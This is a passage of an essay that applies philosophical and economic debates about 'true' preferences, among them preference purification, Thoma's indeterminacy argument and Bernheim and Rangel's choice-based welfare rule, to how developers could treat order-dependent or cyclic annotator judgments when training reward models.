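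A defender of purification might answer that better reasoning would settle what a person prefers. Infante and colleagues test this idea with an imaginary customer, Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine someone with Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Suppose this person considers everything relevant to health and enjoyment and still can't determine which option is better overall. He could take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without any error of reasoning. He could also invent a fixed preference to be consistent, but Joe wouldn't have had that preference all along.

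The argument shows that someone's preference could depend on how the options are displayed without that person making a mistake. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it rests on the assumption that reasoning can't decide between cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When suppliers sell the same energy under complicated tariffs, a customer who fails to find the cheapest has made a mistake, because she surely wants to pay less. Annotators who are trying to pick a working program make a similar mistake if they pick one that crashes, but there is no comparable standard for choosing between a warm answer and a brisk one.

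Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest alternative called regularisation, which means simplifying untidy data to fit a model without claiming to have found the truth behind them. For example, an economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to a person who has two homes. A developer could likewise give each output a single score because training requires one, without claiming that the annotator had that score in mind.

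### Can purification do without an inner agent?

Hausman replied that there is no inner rational agent and that purification doesn't need one. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets them afterwards. These are all real features of her psychology, and together they show that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational.

Philosophers call a person structurally rational if her beliefs, aims and preferences are consistent, however she came to have them. For example, if she intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit, she should also intend to choose fruit. A defender of purification can define a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of her who is structurally rational but otherwise as similar to her as possible. This definition does not require a hidden process in her mind.

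But she could also become consistent by giving up her aim of staying healthy. If the two changes depart equally little from her actual attitudes, consistency doesn't favour either. A defender could break the tie with general knowledge about what is good for people, such as the value of health. But an annotator's intended preference was meant to concern only what she intends, not what is good for her.

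The reply therefore works best when the annotator's other attitudes clearly favour one output. If she wants accurate advice and learns that the answer she chose contains a false claim, that aim gives her a reason to change her choice. But if she values both warmth and brevity and has never decided how to trade them off, her other attitudes may not favour either output.

Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that true preferences may sometimes depend on context, but that economists needn't abandon them as a standard. He thinks economists should instead find out why a particular choice depends on context, because the reason determines whether they may correct it.

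For example, an annotator might choose a serious answer after reading five jokes in a row. If she was tired of jokes, she had a real preference at that moment, though the user who asked for a joke wouldn't share it. If she forgot the request, she made a mistake. A developer who saw only her choice could not tell which had happened.

### When a preference is imprecise

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that even if rational people ought to have consistent preferences, it doesn't follow that economists should describe everyone's welfare with a consistent ranking. There may be several equally good ways to make a person's preferences consistent, and until the person adopts one, their welfare may be indeterminate.

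Thoma illustrates the problem with a choice of equally priced flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who compares the flats by counting their advantages prefers D to C for its size and commute. She prefers E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings. Her preferences form a cycle even though she understands every fact about the flats.

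Reversing any one of these three choices would produce a consistent ranking, with a different flat first each time. Her wishes for space, a short commute and nature need not determine which choice to reverse. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to one comparison of each pair would give all three flats the same score, because each wins once. Equal scores would imply that she is indifferent between the flats, even though she might pay a little extra for the one she prefers in each pair.

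The same thing could happen with three answers that differ in detail, clarity and warmth. The cycles in Arena votes could come from voters with different tastes, but Thoma's example shows that one careful person can produce a cycle too.

Thoma distinguishes this indeterminacy from indifference. If someone were exactly indifferent between two flats, making one slightly larger should lead her to prefer it. If she has never decided how much space is worth a longer commute, her attitudes may still not determine a choice over a range of sizes. A developer could run a similar test by correcting a minor flaw in one of two evenly matched answers. A small improvement would barely change the win rate, so the test would need many comparisons.

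An analyst who acts as if there were a precise answer to what a person prefers may correct a choice that didn't conflict with the person's interests, or may choose a ranking that reflects the analyst's own values. Thoma notes that advocates of nudging, the practice of steering people's choices without restricting them, tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier option. A developer who presumes that annotators really prefer shorter answers could be making the same error.

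### A rule that leaves some pairs unranked

Thoma recommends either admitting that some rankings are indeterminate or openly using a standard other than people's own preferences. For the first approach, Thoma points to the framework in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), which relies only on choices that don't conflict and avoids guessing at hidden preferences.

They separate the options from the conditions of choice, such as the order in which someone sees the options or which of them is the default. These conditions may affect what she chooses but shouldn't affect which option is better for her. If C(X, d) contains the options she would be willing to choose from the set X under the condition d, then x counts as strictly better than y when

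$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every acceptable } (X,d) \text{ in which } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both available}$$

Option x counts as better than option y if a person never chooses y when she could have x. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, neither counts as better. The analyst decides which choices count as evidence and may exclude some, such as those made under confusing or manipulative conditions.

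Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking never contains a cycle, provided the acceptable evidence covers every finite set of options. Pairwise comparisons alone don't meet that requirement, and the choices between Thoma's flats would still produce a cycle. Suppose the person also picks D when all three flats are available. D then ranks above C, and C above E, but D and E are unranked because she picks E when choosing between those two and D when choosing among all three. A developer who found cycles in one annotator's choices could similarly ask her to pick the best of three outputs.

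Varying the presentation order is a simple way to test the rule on annotators. Real choices are noisy, so a single stray click would prevent a ranking if "never" applied strictly. A practical version could require the annotator to choose A more than half the time in both orders. Suppose, as in the earlier example of order bias, that being first adds 1.0 to an output's log-odds of winning. The table compares this version of the rule with a fit that includes order as a separate term.

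| A wins when first | A wins when second | Fit that includes order | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 62% | A better by 1.5 | A better |
| 82% | 38% | A better by 0.5 | No ranking |
| 73% | 27% | Equal | No ranking |

The two methods give different results in the second row, where the annotator usually chooses whichever output comes first. The fit averages the log-odds from the two orders (1.5 and −0.5), which puts A ahead by 0.5. The cautious rule counts neither output as better because her choices conflict.

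The average over both presentation orders seems a reasonable summary of an annotator's choices, because neither order is more correct and hardly anyone thinks that order affects quality. Averaging over wordings is harder to justify because there is no natural list of wordings to average over. A developer who added several alarming descriptions of a reactor request could change the average without learning anything new about what annotators value.

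The cautious rule can leave many pairs unranked. If reward gaps are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an order effect of 1.0 would leave 68% of pairs unranked, and an effect of 0.2 would leave 16%. Each further condition the developer accepts can remove strict rankings but not add them. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if analysts accepted every conceivable condition, choices might provide almost no guidance.

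The rule also doesn't correct an error that occurs under every condition. If annotators favour a long answer in both orders because they overvalue length, the rule still counts the long answer as better. Bernheim and Rangel designed it never to overrule an acceptable choice, so it avoids the charge of paternalism made against automated reweighting. To correct the bias, the developer would need a reason to exclude those choices, such as evidence that the annotators had missed a relevant fact.

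### Training when some pairs have no ranking

An ordinary reward model can't represent the absence of a ranking, because it gives every output a score. Suppose outputs A and B have no ranking, and the developer corrects a typo in A to produce A+. Annotators choose A+ over A regardless of which they see first, but their choice between A+ and B still depends on the order in which they see them. If equal scores meant "no ranking", B would need the same score as both A and A+, but A+ must score higher than A. Dropping the order-dependent comparisons from the training data doesn't solve this, because the reward model will still score B.

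A developer could instead fit a separate reward model for each acceptable condition, such as each wording of the instructions, and count one output as better than another only when every model scores it higher. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this gives the same ranking as their rule if the person chooses consistently within each condition and every set of options can occur under every condition. The developer would still need a way to train a policy on outputs that the models rank differently. One cautious option is to keep the policy's relative odds of those outputs the same as in the starting model, whereas strong training on even a small reward gap would change those odds a lot.

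The economists and philosophers in this debate wrote mostly about consumers and patients, not annotators. Their positions would allow a designer to do the following with the pair in which A wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second.

| Position | What the designer may do |
|---|---|
| Preference purification | Treat the effect of order as a mistake and train on A being better by 0.5 |
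| Infante and colleagues | Use the 0.5 as a simplification, without claiming to have found a hidden preference |
| Hausman and the defence from structural rationality | Favour one output if the annotator's other aims and beliefs support it |
| Abrahamson | Find out why order matters before deciding whether to correct for it |
| Thoma | Leave the pair unranked if her attitudes don't settle it, or openly apply another standard |
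| Bernheim and Rangel | Leave the pair unranked, unless there is a good reason to exclude one of the orders |

The right choice seems to depend on what the annotator was judging. If the outputs are programs and the annotator must pick the one that works, the designer should run them, which is compatible with every position here. If the outputs are two condolence messages, the fitted gap of 0.5 may be convenient for training, but it is poor evidence that anyone who chose B was wrong.

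The designer could also show the annotator both of her choices and ask her to decide between them. Thoma considers this impractical at scale, but it might be feasible for a small number of important pairs. If the annotator recognises that she misread a message the first time, her new choice corrects a mistake. If she says that both messages seemed fine and settles on A to be consistent, the designer has a preference to train on, but the annotator formed it only when asked.
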